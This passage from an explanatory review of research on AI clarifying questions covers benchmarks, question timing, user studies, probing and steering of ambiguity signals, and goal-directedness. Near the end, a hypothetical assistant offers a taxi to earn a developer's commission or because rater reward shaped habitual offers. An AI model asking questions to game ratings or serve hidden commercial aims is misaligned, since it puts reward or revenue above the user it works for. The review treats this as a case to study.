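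The scores also depend on how many of the requests are incomplete. If all 100 were incomplete, a system that always asked would get 100% on every measure. ClarEval has this weakness because every item in it is ambiguous, so an agent cannot lose marks for questioning a clear request.

Recall and accuracy can be hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test instructions were vague. Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT, the training method that rewards questions for improving the final result, on IN3, a benchmark that includes both vague and complete instructions. The system asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions (its recall) and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions (its accuracy). If half the instructions were vague, it needlessly questioned about 18% of the complete ones, so it distinguished vague from complete instructions fairly well. If nine in ten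 were vague, it needlessly questioned about 31% of the complete ones, and a system that always asked would have been more accurate, at 90%.

### What to ask

ClarifyCodeBench tests whether a system can identify what information is missing from a task, as well as notice that something is missing. It has 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete task comes with a list of the questions that a good programmer would need to ask. GPT-4o judges whether a system's questions match those on the list, taking the majority of three judgements. Here, precision is the share of the system's questions that match a listed question it has not already covered, and recall is the share of listed questions that it asks.

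*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on this benchmark, allowing up to five questions per task. With the benchmark's ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 59% but a recall of only 15%, meaning that most of its questions were useful but it missed most of the questions it should have asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best recall, 32%, with a precision of 45%. All the models ran with low reasoning effort, so these scores may understate what they can do.

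Fang and colleagues then tested a method for choosing questions. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes many possible questions, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the task description already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
4. Software runs all six programs on the same inputs. A question survives if at least two programs in each group agree on an output for some input, and the two groups' outputs differ.
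5. The model chooses from the surviving questions one at a time, taking the user's earlier answers into account, and stops when it needs no more.

A clarifying question can be judged by whether its answer would change what the system produces. If a user asks for a program that removes duplicate names from a list, "Should Anna and ANNA count as the same name?" would pass this test, because the answer changes what the program does. A question about why the user wants the list probably would not. This is a rough version of the value-of-information test, because it leaves out how likely or important the change is.

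Averaged across the four models, the method raised recall from 19% to 38% and precision from 42% to 45%. The gain in recall is evidence that the models could write many of the questions they had failed to ask. When Fang and colleagues had the models repeatedly add to their lists of possible questions, the lists included most of the needed questions after about four rounds, along with many unnecessary ones. So the models had trouble selecting questions as well as thinking of them. The scoring also treats the benchmark's list of needed questions as complete, so a sensible question missing from it would lower a system's precision.

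Li and colleagues also measured how efficiently agents ask, by recording the turn on which an agent recovered each missing requirement. They average this only over the requirements that the agent did recover, which can make a poor agent look efficient. CodeLlama-70B took 1.60 turns on average and Claude Opus 4.1 took 1.90, but CodeLlama recovered only 39% of the missing requirements and Claude recovered 93%. Li and colleagues therefore added a score that combines completeness and speed:

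EAR = (1/*N*) Σ 1/log₂(turn + 1)

Here *N* is the number of missing requirements, and the sum covers only those the agent recovered. A requirement recovered on the first turn counts as 1, on the second as 0.63, and on the third as 0.5. Claude scores 0.61 and CodeLlama 0.28.

The best agent, GPT5-Coder, scored 0.72. It recovered 95% of the missing requirements in an average of 1.49 turns, partly because it tends to put several questions into one message. The number of turns does not reflect how much work each message gives the user, so an agent could score well by sending a long list of questions at once.

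### When to ask

An agent doing a long task can ask a clarifying question at the start, in the middle or near the end. An early question may be unnecessary, because the agent might find the answer while working, but an agent that waits may build on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

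The paper expresses this as a limit on what an answer can be worth:

VoI(*t*) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VoI(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, and *C*(*t*) measures how much the work done by time *t* depends on the missing detail, from 0 to 1. If *C* is 0.6, the answer retains at most 40% of its original value. The researchers expected *C* to rise quickly for a missing goal, which affects nearly everything an agent does, and more slowly for a missing input (such as which file to use), which affects only some steps.

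To test this, they used 84 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks and ran up to four models on each, for more than 6,000 runs. The agents could not ask questions, so the researchers inserted a message with the missing detail, such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model usually took when it had the full request. The experiment therefore measures how much an answer helps at each point, separately from a model's ability to realise that it needs one.

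The researchers conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs keeps some value until about halfway. They also conclude that getting an answer in the second half of the work can be worse than getting none. These conclusions rest mainly on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with software tools. The results from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks, are less severe. The table shows the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded.

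| Missing detail | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, the benefit of receiving information about the goal fell sharply between 10% and 30% of the way through a task, which supports the advice to check the goal within the first few actions. The contrast with inputs is much weaker, because information about either one had lost about three quarters of its benefit over that interval. Information about inputs kept its small remaining advantage until halfway, but this was only 0.03 above never receiving it.

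The evidence that late answers do harm is also weak. It comes mostly from withheld inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents that received the detail at 90% scored 0.25 and those that never received it scored 0.33. That is a difference of about two of the 28 combinations of model and task. In the coding tasks, even an answer at 90% was better than none for both goals and inputs. But some of those tasks took a single action, so all five messages arrived at once, which would make timing seem less important than it is. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with the full request, and timing made little clear difference.

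The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could choose to ask questions, using tasks from TheAgentCompany that each lacked a detail. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That is hard to judge from its ask rate, because every task lacked a detail, though agents could complete some tasks without it. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of sessions compared with 11%, though the models differ in many other ways.

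### Whether the system uses the answer

An agent can ask a good question at the right time and still mishandle the reply. Huang and colleagues describe a simulated traveller who tells the agent she wants "the same airline logo on every plane". In one run, the untrained model copied this phrase into a search, which failed. The model trained with CLEAT chose an itinerary with a single airline. The researchers selected this single pair of runs as an illustration, but it shows why getting an answer should not count as understanding it.

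Success at the task does not prove that the system got the information it needed. On AskMind, a set of questions with missing information, the CLEAT system gave the correct final answer 48% of the time but resolved every missing point in only 35% of cases. In at least 13% of cases, it reached the right answer with some points unresolved. It may have guessed well, or those points may not have affected the answer.

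Agents that search the web can also look for the missing detail themselves. DiscoBench, a 2026 benchmark by researchers at Tencent Hunyuan and Tsinghua University, tests how they choose between searching, asking and answering. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking* reports that it contains 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points. For instance, a description might fit two people, or a question about a game might not specify the version. Each task has several checkpoints, and an agent that picks the wrong person at one will research that person from then on. If the agent asks a useful question, a simulated user gives it a prepared clue.

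The best of the 11 models, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 57% of the checkpoints but completed only 39.8% of the tasks, because one unresolved ambiguity often made the final answer wrong. Removing the ambiguities raised the models' scores by 27 to 40 percentage points.

The models succeeded at 93.4% of ambiguous checkpoints when they searched and then asked the user, compared with 56.5% when they guessed without asking and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Models may have searched most at the hardest checkpoints, where their success rate would be lower whatever they did next, so the 51.9% figure doesn't show that the extra searching did harm. The rate after asking is high partly because, by design, a useful question always got a clue in reply.

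The results show that asking often and asking well are different abilities. Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of them were useful, meaning they led to progress. MiniMax M2.7 asked far more often, and about 61% to 67% of its questions were useful. A developer who compared only the usefulness of the questions would prefer Qwen, even though it completed fewer tasks than MiniMax (12.3% versus 16.1%).

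### Do the tests measure the right thing?

The instructions in a test can lead a system to ask questions it might not otherwise ask. Li and colleagues encouraged all their agents to clarify, so the scores show how well the agents ask when told to, which depends on following instructions as much as on noticing missing information. A booking system that passed might never ask anything under an ordinary prompt.

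The Decoder reports that researchers ran DiscoBench with and without telling the models to watch for ambiguity and ask if in doubt. With the instruction, the average F1 for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of research tasks completed rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Deleting a detail from a problem can also leave signs that something is missing. In one AskMind problem, the system has to find an odd number *t* between 0 and 23 such that *t* + 2 is the inverse of *t* modulo some number, but that number has been deleted. A system could notice the gap without trying to solve the problem, because "modulo" has to be followed by a number. The remaining text also contains a clue to the missing modulus, which is 23, the same as the upper limit. Huang and colleagues report that their system asked for the modulus and solved the problem, while two systems trained by other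 methods assumed a value. This result does not show whether their system noticed that it could not do the calculation or only that the sentence looked unfinished.

Li and colleagues checked whether their ambiguous items sounded natural. Two experts rated 50 of them, along with real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, without knowing where each came from. On a five-point scale, the altered items averaged 4.12 and the real ones 4.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the wording was natural, but a natural-sounding request can still contain a cue that a model has learned to associate with asking a clarifying question.

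ClarifyCodeBench includes complete tasks, which helps, but a system might learn to distinguish edited tasks from unedited ones. A stricter control would edit both kinds, deleting a necessary detail from some tasks and an unnecessary one from others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* classifies missing details by whether agents fail without them or succeed anyway, so its tasks could provide this control. A system that asks because it needs information should ask about necessary details much more often than unnecessary ones, while a system that responds to gaps in the text should ask about both.

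Simulated users create other problems. A simulated user normally has the answer, never tires of questions and does not change its mind. It may also make mistakes that a real user would not. In Battleship, for example, Llama-4-Scout often gave wrong answers about a board it could see. An agent may therefore fail only because it was given a wrong answer. A scripted user can also fail to recognise a good question that the script's author did not expect.

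Automated judges also make mistakes. ClarifyCodeBench takes the majority of three judgements, which reduces random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time. For CLEAT, one language model both played the user and judged the results. If that model misunderstood a task, it could give a misleading answer and then approve work based on it.

Even the scores within one benchmark can be hard to reconcile. ClarEval measures how many of the user's main intentions an agent asks about, first in a single message and then over a whole conversation. By the benchmark's definition, continuing the conversation cannot reduce the number of intentions covered. Yet all 11 agents scored lower over the whole conversation, with GPT5-Coder falling from 0.87 to 0.53. Perhaps the agents asked fewer questions at the start when they knew they could ask more later, or the two procedures counted questions differently.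 Either way, the scores depend heavily on how the researchers set up the conversation.

### How questions affect the people who answer them

None of these benchmarks measures what happens to users after they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation immediately.

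Every decision had three parts, each with one fixed requirement and one open preference. A person buying a smart lock, for instance, needed it installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether she would rather install it herself or have someone do it. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance with a language model. Of every three, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. The assistant might suggest a lock that the user could install herself, as she preferred, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by checking the recommendation against them.

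People who answered questions felt better understood by the assistant (an average of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group). They were also more satisfied (5.3 compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 compared with 5.7). They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged, both correct ones (76% compared with 61%) and flawed ones (52% compared with 39%).

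Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant used people's answers to match its recommendations to their preferences, whereas the other group received options chosen at random. People who had answered questions asked for changes on grounds of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% in the other group. Some people in the other group may have rejected a flawed recommendation because they disliked a different part of it, without noticing the mistake. Acceptance of the paragraph with the mistake was 66% with questions and 57% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they opened the sources or pointed out the mistake.

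Stronger evidence of reduced checking comes from comparisons within the group that answered questions. The assistant asked about two of the three parts of each decision. People pointed out the mistake 23% of the time when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it was in the remaining part. A user who had told the assistant that she would install the lock herself may have felt that installation was settled, though her answer did not affect whether the lock would arrive in time.

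Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of seeing one's preference in the recommendation. People may scrutinize a recommendation less when it matches what they have just said, even if they volunteered the information. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group recommendations that match their preferences without asking them anything first. The decisions in the experiment also had no real consequences, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

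The experiment nevertheless gives a reason not to evaluate clarifying questions by user satisfaction alone. Both versions of the assistant broke a requirement in two of every three recommendations, yet people were happier with the version that asked questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check the parts of its answer that it has asked about more carefully, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there.

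## Do models ask because they are uncertain?

A model asks "This Friday or next?" because it is uncertain only if it registers that the date is open and this leads it to ask. Researchers have looked for this connection by comparing how models judge a question they are given with how they respond to it, by comparing the questions models ask with those people ask, and by reading and altering the numbers inside models.

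### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which human annotators judged 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 had different actresses. The models were asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous in one condition and to answer it in another. GPT-5 nano checked whether each reply in the second condition contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

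Eight of the ten models labeled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When they had to answer the same questions, seven gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and no model asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous without showing it. They suspect that training rewards helpful-looking answers more than expressions of doubt.

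The evidence for "knowing" is weaker than these figures suggest, because a model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones. A fairer measure is

balanced accuracy = (share of ambiguous questions called ambiguous + share of clear questions called clear) / 2

A model that guesses or always gives the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The table shows balanced accuracy for six of the models, calculated from Su and Cardie's figures, and how often each model asked for clarification when it had to answer.

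| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Balanced accuracy | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 62% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 59% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 55% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
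| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Across all ten models, balanced accuracy ranged from 51% to 62% and averaged 56%. Most of the models' apparent ability to recognize ambiguity therefore came from a tendency to classify any question as ambiguous. Annotators judged the questions against a limited set of Wikipedia passages, so some that they labelled clear may have been ambiguous. But GPT-4.1 also classified 52% of the rewritten questions as ambiguous, and these were each supposed to have only one interpretation.

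The models did somewhat better when they could see the Wikipedia passages, with balanced accuracy rising for nine of the ten, to an average of 60%. Su and Cardie interpret the passages as a superficial cue that makes models more likely to call a question clear. But that shift alone would have changed balanced accuracy very little, so the passages apparently gave the models some real help.

It is also doubtful that the models had this knowledge while answering. The judging prompt listed signs of ambiguity, such as a question that could refer to different people or periods, and instructed the models to give the possible interpretations. These instructions may have caused the models to detect ambiguities that had not affected their ordinary answers.

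Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for clarification most often, but they did so slightly more for clear questions than for ambiguous ones, so their asking did not depend on ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective and had the highest balanced accuracy, but it asked only about 13 clarifying questions in the ambiguous group and one in the clear group.

Even these small rates are unreliable, because the judge model's labels were inconsistent. The judge labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, none as containing a refusal and 0.3% as containing a clarifying question. At least 99.2% of the replies must therefore have contained only an answer, but the judge labeled only 91.7% that way. This gap is larger than any of the ask rates. The judge also had no category for replies that covered several interpretations, so a reply that named all three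 Annies would have counted as a direct answer.

The study therefore gives little support to the idea that models recognize ambiguity clearly but hide it. The models it tested rarely asked questions when told to answer, but the newest dates from 2025, so current assistants may behave differently.

### When people ask and when models ask

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) found that people playing a building game, too, do not always ask when a reference is ambiguous. In the game, the Architect sees a target structure and describes it to the Builder, who places coloured blocks. The researchers used 100 conversations in which experts had marked the ambiguous references and the clarifying questions. They gave language models the same conversations up to selected points and had them reply.

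The conversations contained 40 ambiguous references, such as "the same thing on the other side". A player later asked a clarifying question about something close to the ambiguity in only one case. People mostly asked about the task itself. For example, when an Architect requested two orange blocks without mentioning their direction, the Builder asked "how should they be oriented". Builders also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", which the models never did.

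Guessing makes sense in this game because the Builder can easily remove a misplaced block, and the Architect will usually point out the mistake. Placing a block is therefore another way to find out what the Architect meant, so an uncertain Builder can have good reason not to ask. The models could not use this strategy because they wrote only one reply at each point and never saw the Architect's reaction.

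Sixteen of the ambiguous references were to blocks or places in the game. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of these and DeepSeek-R1 8B about three, while the human Builders asked about none. But the models' prompt included a rule that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear. The human Builders had no such rule, so the comparison does not show that the models were more sensitive to ambiguity.

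Madge and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason helps models ask questions. Across the selected points, Llama 2 asked 276 questions with the ordinary prompt, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when it also saw a worked example. However, the worked example ended with a question about which of three blue blocks the Architect meant, so the model may have asked more because it was copying the example.

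*Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) compared human questions with a direct measure of a model's uncertainty. In the study's drawing game, a Teller describes a picture made of clip art and a Drawer tries to recreate it. The model playing the Drawer was a small neural network that assigned probabilities to an object being small, medium or large. The entropy of these probabilities measured its uncertainty about the size.

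The model's uncertainty about what to draw was a poor guide to when human Drawers had asked questions. Its average precision at predicting them was 0.188, compared with 0.142 for random guesses. People were also inconsistent about asking. In 2,274 conversations, the Teller's first instruction mentioned an object without its size. The Drawer responded with a clarifying question in 23% of these, and only 27% of those questions were about size. So the Drawer immediately asked for the missing size in only about 6% of these conversations.

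The researchers then let the model ask "what size is the tree?" and similar questions, and compared several ways of deciding when it should:

| When the model asks | Sizes correct |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% |
| When human players had asked about size | 77.3% |
| When a network trained on human decisions predicts a question | 80.1% |
| When its own uncertainty is high (strictest threshold) | 82.4% |
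| When its own uncertainty is moderate or high (loosest threshold) | 87.3% |

The model did best when it asked about 3.5 questions per conversation. With the strictest threshold, it asked about one and still did better than with the network trained on human decisions, which asked up to 1.5. The advantage of using the model's own uncertainty therefore did not come just from asking more questions.

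These results show a problem with learning to ask by imitation. A human Drawer asks questions to fill gaps in her own knowledge, and the model may have different gaps. If it learns to ask where people asked, it will request some details it could have worked out and guess others it should have requested.

The version with a threshold asks because it is uncertain, since Testoni and Fernández programmed it to measure the entropy and ask a question when the value is high enough. Nobody builds a connection between uncertainty and asking into an ordinary language model, so researchers have to find out whether training has produced one.

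### Reading ambiguity from inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers. A common kind calculates

P(ambiguous) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

Here **h** is the list of activations, and the weights **w** and the number *b* are learned from examples labelled ambiguous or clear. The product **w** · **h** multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations must contain information that correlates with ambiguity.

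*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) applies a probe like this to activations averaged across a question, then identifies the neurons that contribute most to the prediction. It reports that a small number of neurons carry a strong signal of whether the question is ambiguous.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A thermometer can show the right temperature even if nobody has connected it to the heating. To find out whether an internal signal affects behaviour, researchers can change it, which is called steering. One method averages the activations for ambiguous inputs, subtracts the average for clear ones, and adds the difference, **v**, while the model is running:

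**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

A positive α pushes the activations towards those typical of ambiguous inputs, and a negative α pushes them the other way. If the model's output changes as expected, the direction **v** has some influence on the output.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, found such directions by comparing ambiguous sentences with rewritten versions that had only one meaning. They then asked models whether sentences were ambiguous and measured

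ψ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

For each sentence, they calculated how much ψ changed between steering towards ambiguity and steering away from it. The change was larger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. This effect was weak, but it suggests that the directions do more than make the model say "yes".

In one of their examples, steering made a model talk about ambiguity without making it any better at finding it. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the model normally said that the question was unambiguous. With the ambiguity direction added, it said that the phrase could be ambiguous because different people have held the title, even though the word "current" makes clear which person is meant.

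Nikas and colleagues also used the ambiguity directions to train models to give more accurate confidence estimates. On one set of questions, ordinary extra training cut the calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, from 0.54 to 0.13. Guiding the training with the ambiguity directions cut it to 0.09, compared with 0.14 for random directions. This suggests that the ambiguity directions are somehow related to confidence. But the researchers note that they did not separate ambiguity from uncertainty or difficulty, and did not test whether steering made models ask clarifying questions.

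*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) helps explain what it might mean for a model to represent a missing detail. The researchers trained small language models on texts in which invented words each replaced a pair of real words. Some pairs were unrelated, such as "marmalade" and "structure", which both became "structalade". Others were similar, such as "mango" and "papaya", which both became "papango". The activations showed that the models used context to work out which meaning a word like "structalade" had. Words like "papango" kept their general meaning, as if the model had represented a fruit without specifying which one.

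Training on text alone can therefore produce representations that leave a detail open. A booking model might similarly represent a Friday without settling which one. But leaving a detail open is different from registering that it is open, and a model would need something more like the latter to decide to ask.

### From a signal to a question

*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could make models ask for clarification when answering questions about pictures. For example, "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the picture shows several men, and the model should ask which one. The steering direction came from pairs of replies, one asking for clarification and the other choosing an interpretation. It represented the difference between asking and answering, whereas Nikas and colleagues' directions represented the difference between ambiguous and clear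 inputs.

Without help, the three models almost never asked. The researchers then tried steering, an instruction to ask if it was unclear what the question referred to, and both together. For one model, Qwen3-VL, the shares of ambiguous questions that led to a clarifying question were:

- 3% with steering alone
- 44% with the instruction alone
- 92% with both

With the combination, the model asked almost regardless of whether the question was ambiguous. Half of the test questions were clear and half were ambiguous, and the model's overall accuracy in deciding whether to ask was only 51.3%. Its asking about the ambiguous questions is therefore weak evidence that the combination released an ability the model already had.

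With the instruction alone, the model's accuracy was 63.0%. This implies that it asked for clarification on roughly 18% of the clear questions, compared with 44% of the ambiguous ones, so its asking depended somewhat on ambiguity when the prompt told it what to do. Steering made the model ask much more often, but it then asked almost as often on clear questions as on ambiguous ones.

To restore it, the researchers added a probe that predicted whether each question was ambiguous. The software steered the model towards asking when the probe predicted ambiguity and towards answering otherwise. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose to 73.8%, and to 92.7% when the researchers used the correct labels instead of the probe's predictions.

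The remaining errors came mainly from the probe, which classified 77.2% of the questions in this test correctly. So the model could usually ask or answer appropriately when told which to do, but the signal from its activations was far from perfect. This differs from a case where the model knows that a question is ambiguous but fails to show it.

This set was made by removing or blurring information in clear questions, so part of the signal may also reflect wording, as with other tests made by deleting details. On another set, where the models had to describe several possible answers instead of asking, the probe was right 93.8% of the time.

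The probe always read Qwen3-VL's activations, even when it controlled the other two models. Those models did just as well on the clarification test, with accuracies of 73.2% and 75.2%. When one of them asked which man the user meant, the signal that steered it towards asking came from Qwen3-VL. The complete system asked because it had detected an ambiguity, but this does not show that the model writing the question had detected one.

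These experiments suggest that an internal sign of ambiguity, a tendency to ask and a connection between the two can exist separately. In Qwen3-VL, the instruction seems to have strengthened the connection, steering mainly made the model more likely to ask, and the probe added a second connection from outside the model. Steering alone had a weak effect, but the researchers may have chosen an ineffective direction or layer, so this is not good evidence that the model lacks its own connection. They also tested only fairly small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

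### Why Claude Code asks more on complex tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Anthropic suggests that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

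Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for its stops. The most common were:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was to clarify a request. An agent may offer a choice between approaches because it is uncertain what the user wants, or because it has learned that users like to decide. An agent that needs a password may be certain that it lacks one, and an agent that asks for approval may be following a rule. A rise in the total number of questions could therefore have several causes.

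Claude may pause on complex tasks because it registers its own uncertainty, much as monkeys may skip a trial when their memory is weak. Alternatively, those tasks may resemble the ones on which training rewarded it for pausing.

Complex tasks may also have more gaps. If an agent had a 10% chance of asking about each gap, it would ask on 10% of tasks with one gap and 27% of tasks with three. Its ask rate would more than double even if its uncertainty had no effect on whether it asked.

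Product features could matter too. Anthropic mentions Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before making changes, and people may use it more for complex work.

The data on interruptions suggest that Claude does not always ask when it should. The most common reason people gave for interrupting (32%) was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases, a question from Claude could have made the interruption unnecessary. But Claude also classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not inspect the conversations directly because of its privacy rules.

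### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the complexity of a task, the completeness of the request and the model's knowledge. For example, researchers could have a model turn a company's invoices into a spreadsheet. A simple task might involve five similar invoices, and a complex one might involve fifty invoices in several formats. Some requests would specify the currency for the totals, and others would leave it out.

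The researchers would then train two copies of the model on documents about the company. One copy's documents would mention that the company always reports in euros, while the other's would leave out the currency. Both copies would receive the same requests, so if only the second copy asked about the currency, the wording or complexity of the request could not explain the difference.

The explanations predict different patterns of asking about the currency:

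| Task | Currency in the request? | Does the model know it from training? | If uncertainty causes asking | If gaps in the request do | If complexity does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Simple | No | Yes | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Simple | No | No | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Complex | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Complex | No | Yes | Rarely | Often | Often |
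| Complex | No | No | Often | Often | Often |

The researchers would need to check that the two copies differed in uncertainty. They could have each copy do the task 20 times without letting it ask questions. If the first copy always used euros while the second used euros in some runs and dollars in others, only the second would have been uncertain. But the second copy might choose dollars every time, because dollars are common in its general training data. It would then lack the right information without being uncertain, and a model that asks only when uncertain would not ask.

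Complex tasks could also make the model uncertain about how to do the work, and the user may not be able to help with that. The researchers should therefore use long tasks made up of steps that the model performs reliably, and count questions about the currency separately from other questions. They should also allow the model to ask questions without instructing it to.

Steering would test this further. Suppose a probe found a signal that was strong in the copy that didn't know the currency and weak in the copy that did. The researchers could reduce the signal in the first copy and increase it in the second. If uncertainty causes the questions, the first copy should stop asking about the currency and guess, while the second should start asking about it despite its training. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions should not have this effect. If the second copy started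 asking about everything, the researchers would probably have found a general tendency to ask, as in Riedler and colleagues' steering experiment, rather than uncertainty about the currency.

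## Does asking show that the system has a goal, and whose goal is it?

Even if the invoice experiment showed that a model asks about the currency because it is uncertain, we wouldn't know what goal the question serves, if any. The model might be trying to get the spreadsheet right or to please whoever rates its work. Or it might have no goal, and ask only because training connected its uncertainty to asking.

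### One question, four goals

A user has just booked dinner, and her assistant outputs "Would you like a taxi home as well?" This question could serve any of four things:

- The user's task. The trains stop early that evening, and without a taxi she would be stranded.
- The developer's aim. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on taxis.
- The reward used in training. Raters gave higher scores to replies that ended with an offer, so training made offers more likely, though nobody at the company cares about taxis.
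- A goal that the system itself represents. Something inside the model stands for the user getting home, and the question results from it.

A question can serve the user's or developer's goals, or increase the reward, even if the model has no goals. When a cashier says "Anything else?" to every customer, the question serves the shop's aim of selling more, whatever the cashier wants. ELIZA's "Please go on" served Weizenbaum's aim of keeping the conversation going. A goal would be the system's own only if the system represented it, though it could still match the user's or developer's goal. Developers generally hope that an assistant will represent the user's task as its goal, but it might instead represent getting high ratings, or earning a commission if its prompt mentions one.

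Changing the circumstances helps to separate these possibilities. If the assistant asks because of the user's need, it should stop asking when it knows the trains run all night. If it has learned from ratings to make offers habitually, it would also make them after tasks that leave nothing useful to do. The commission's influence is harder to detect from the conversation, because if the commission ended, the model would keep asking unless its prompt mentioned the commission. The company, however, might rewrite the prompt or retrain the model, so we have to look at which behaviour the company keeps and which it removes to find the developer's aim.

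### How much of its ability does a model use?

If a system has a goal, it should use the abilities it has to reach it. Poor results alone don't show that a system isn't trying, because it may lack the ability. Everitt and colleagues therefore compared what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

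where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average result that something with the model's abilities could get. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model is not given their heights. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to 0.2 cm. Each measurement is an information-seeking action, and the model has to decide when to stop.

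To find out how accurately each model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task of estimating the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size for every block and always chose the two that seemed tallest. With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17 cm because of its measurement errors, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, the model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. The half centimetre between 17 and 17.5 cm does not lower the model's score, because that loss comes from imperfect measurement.

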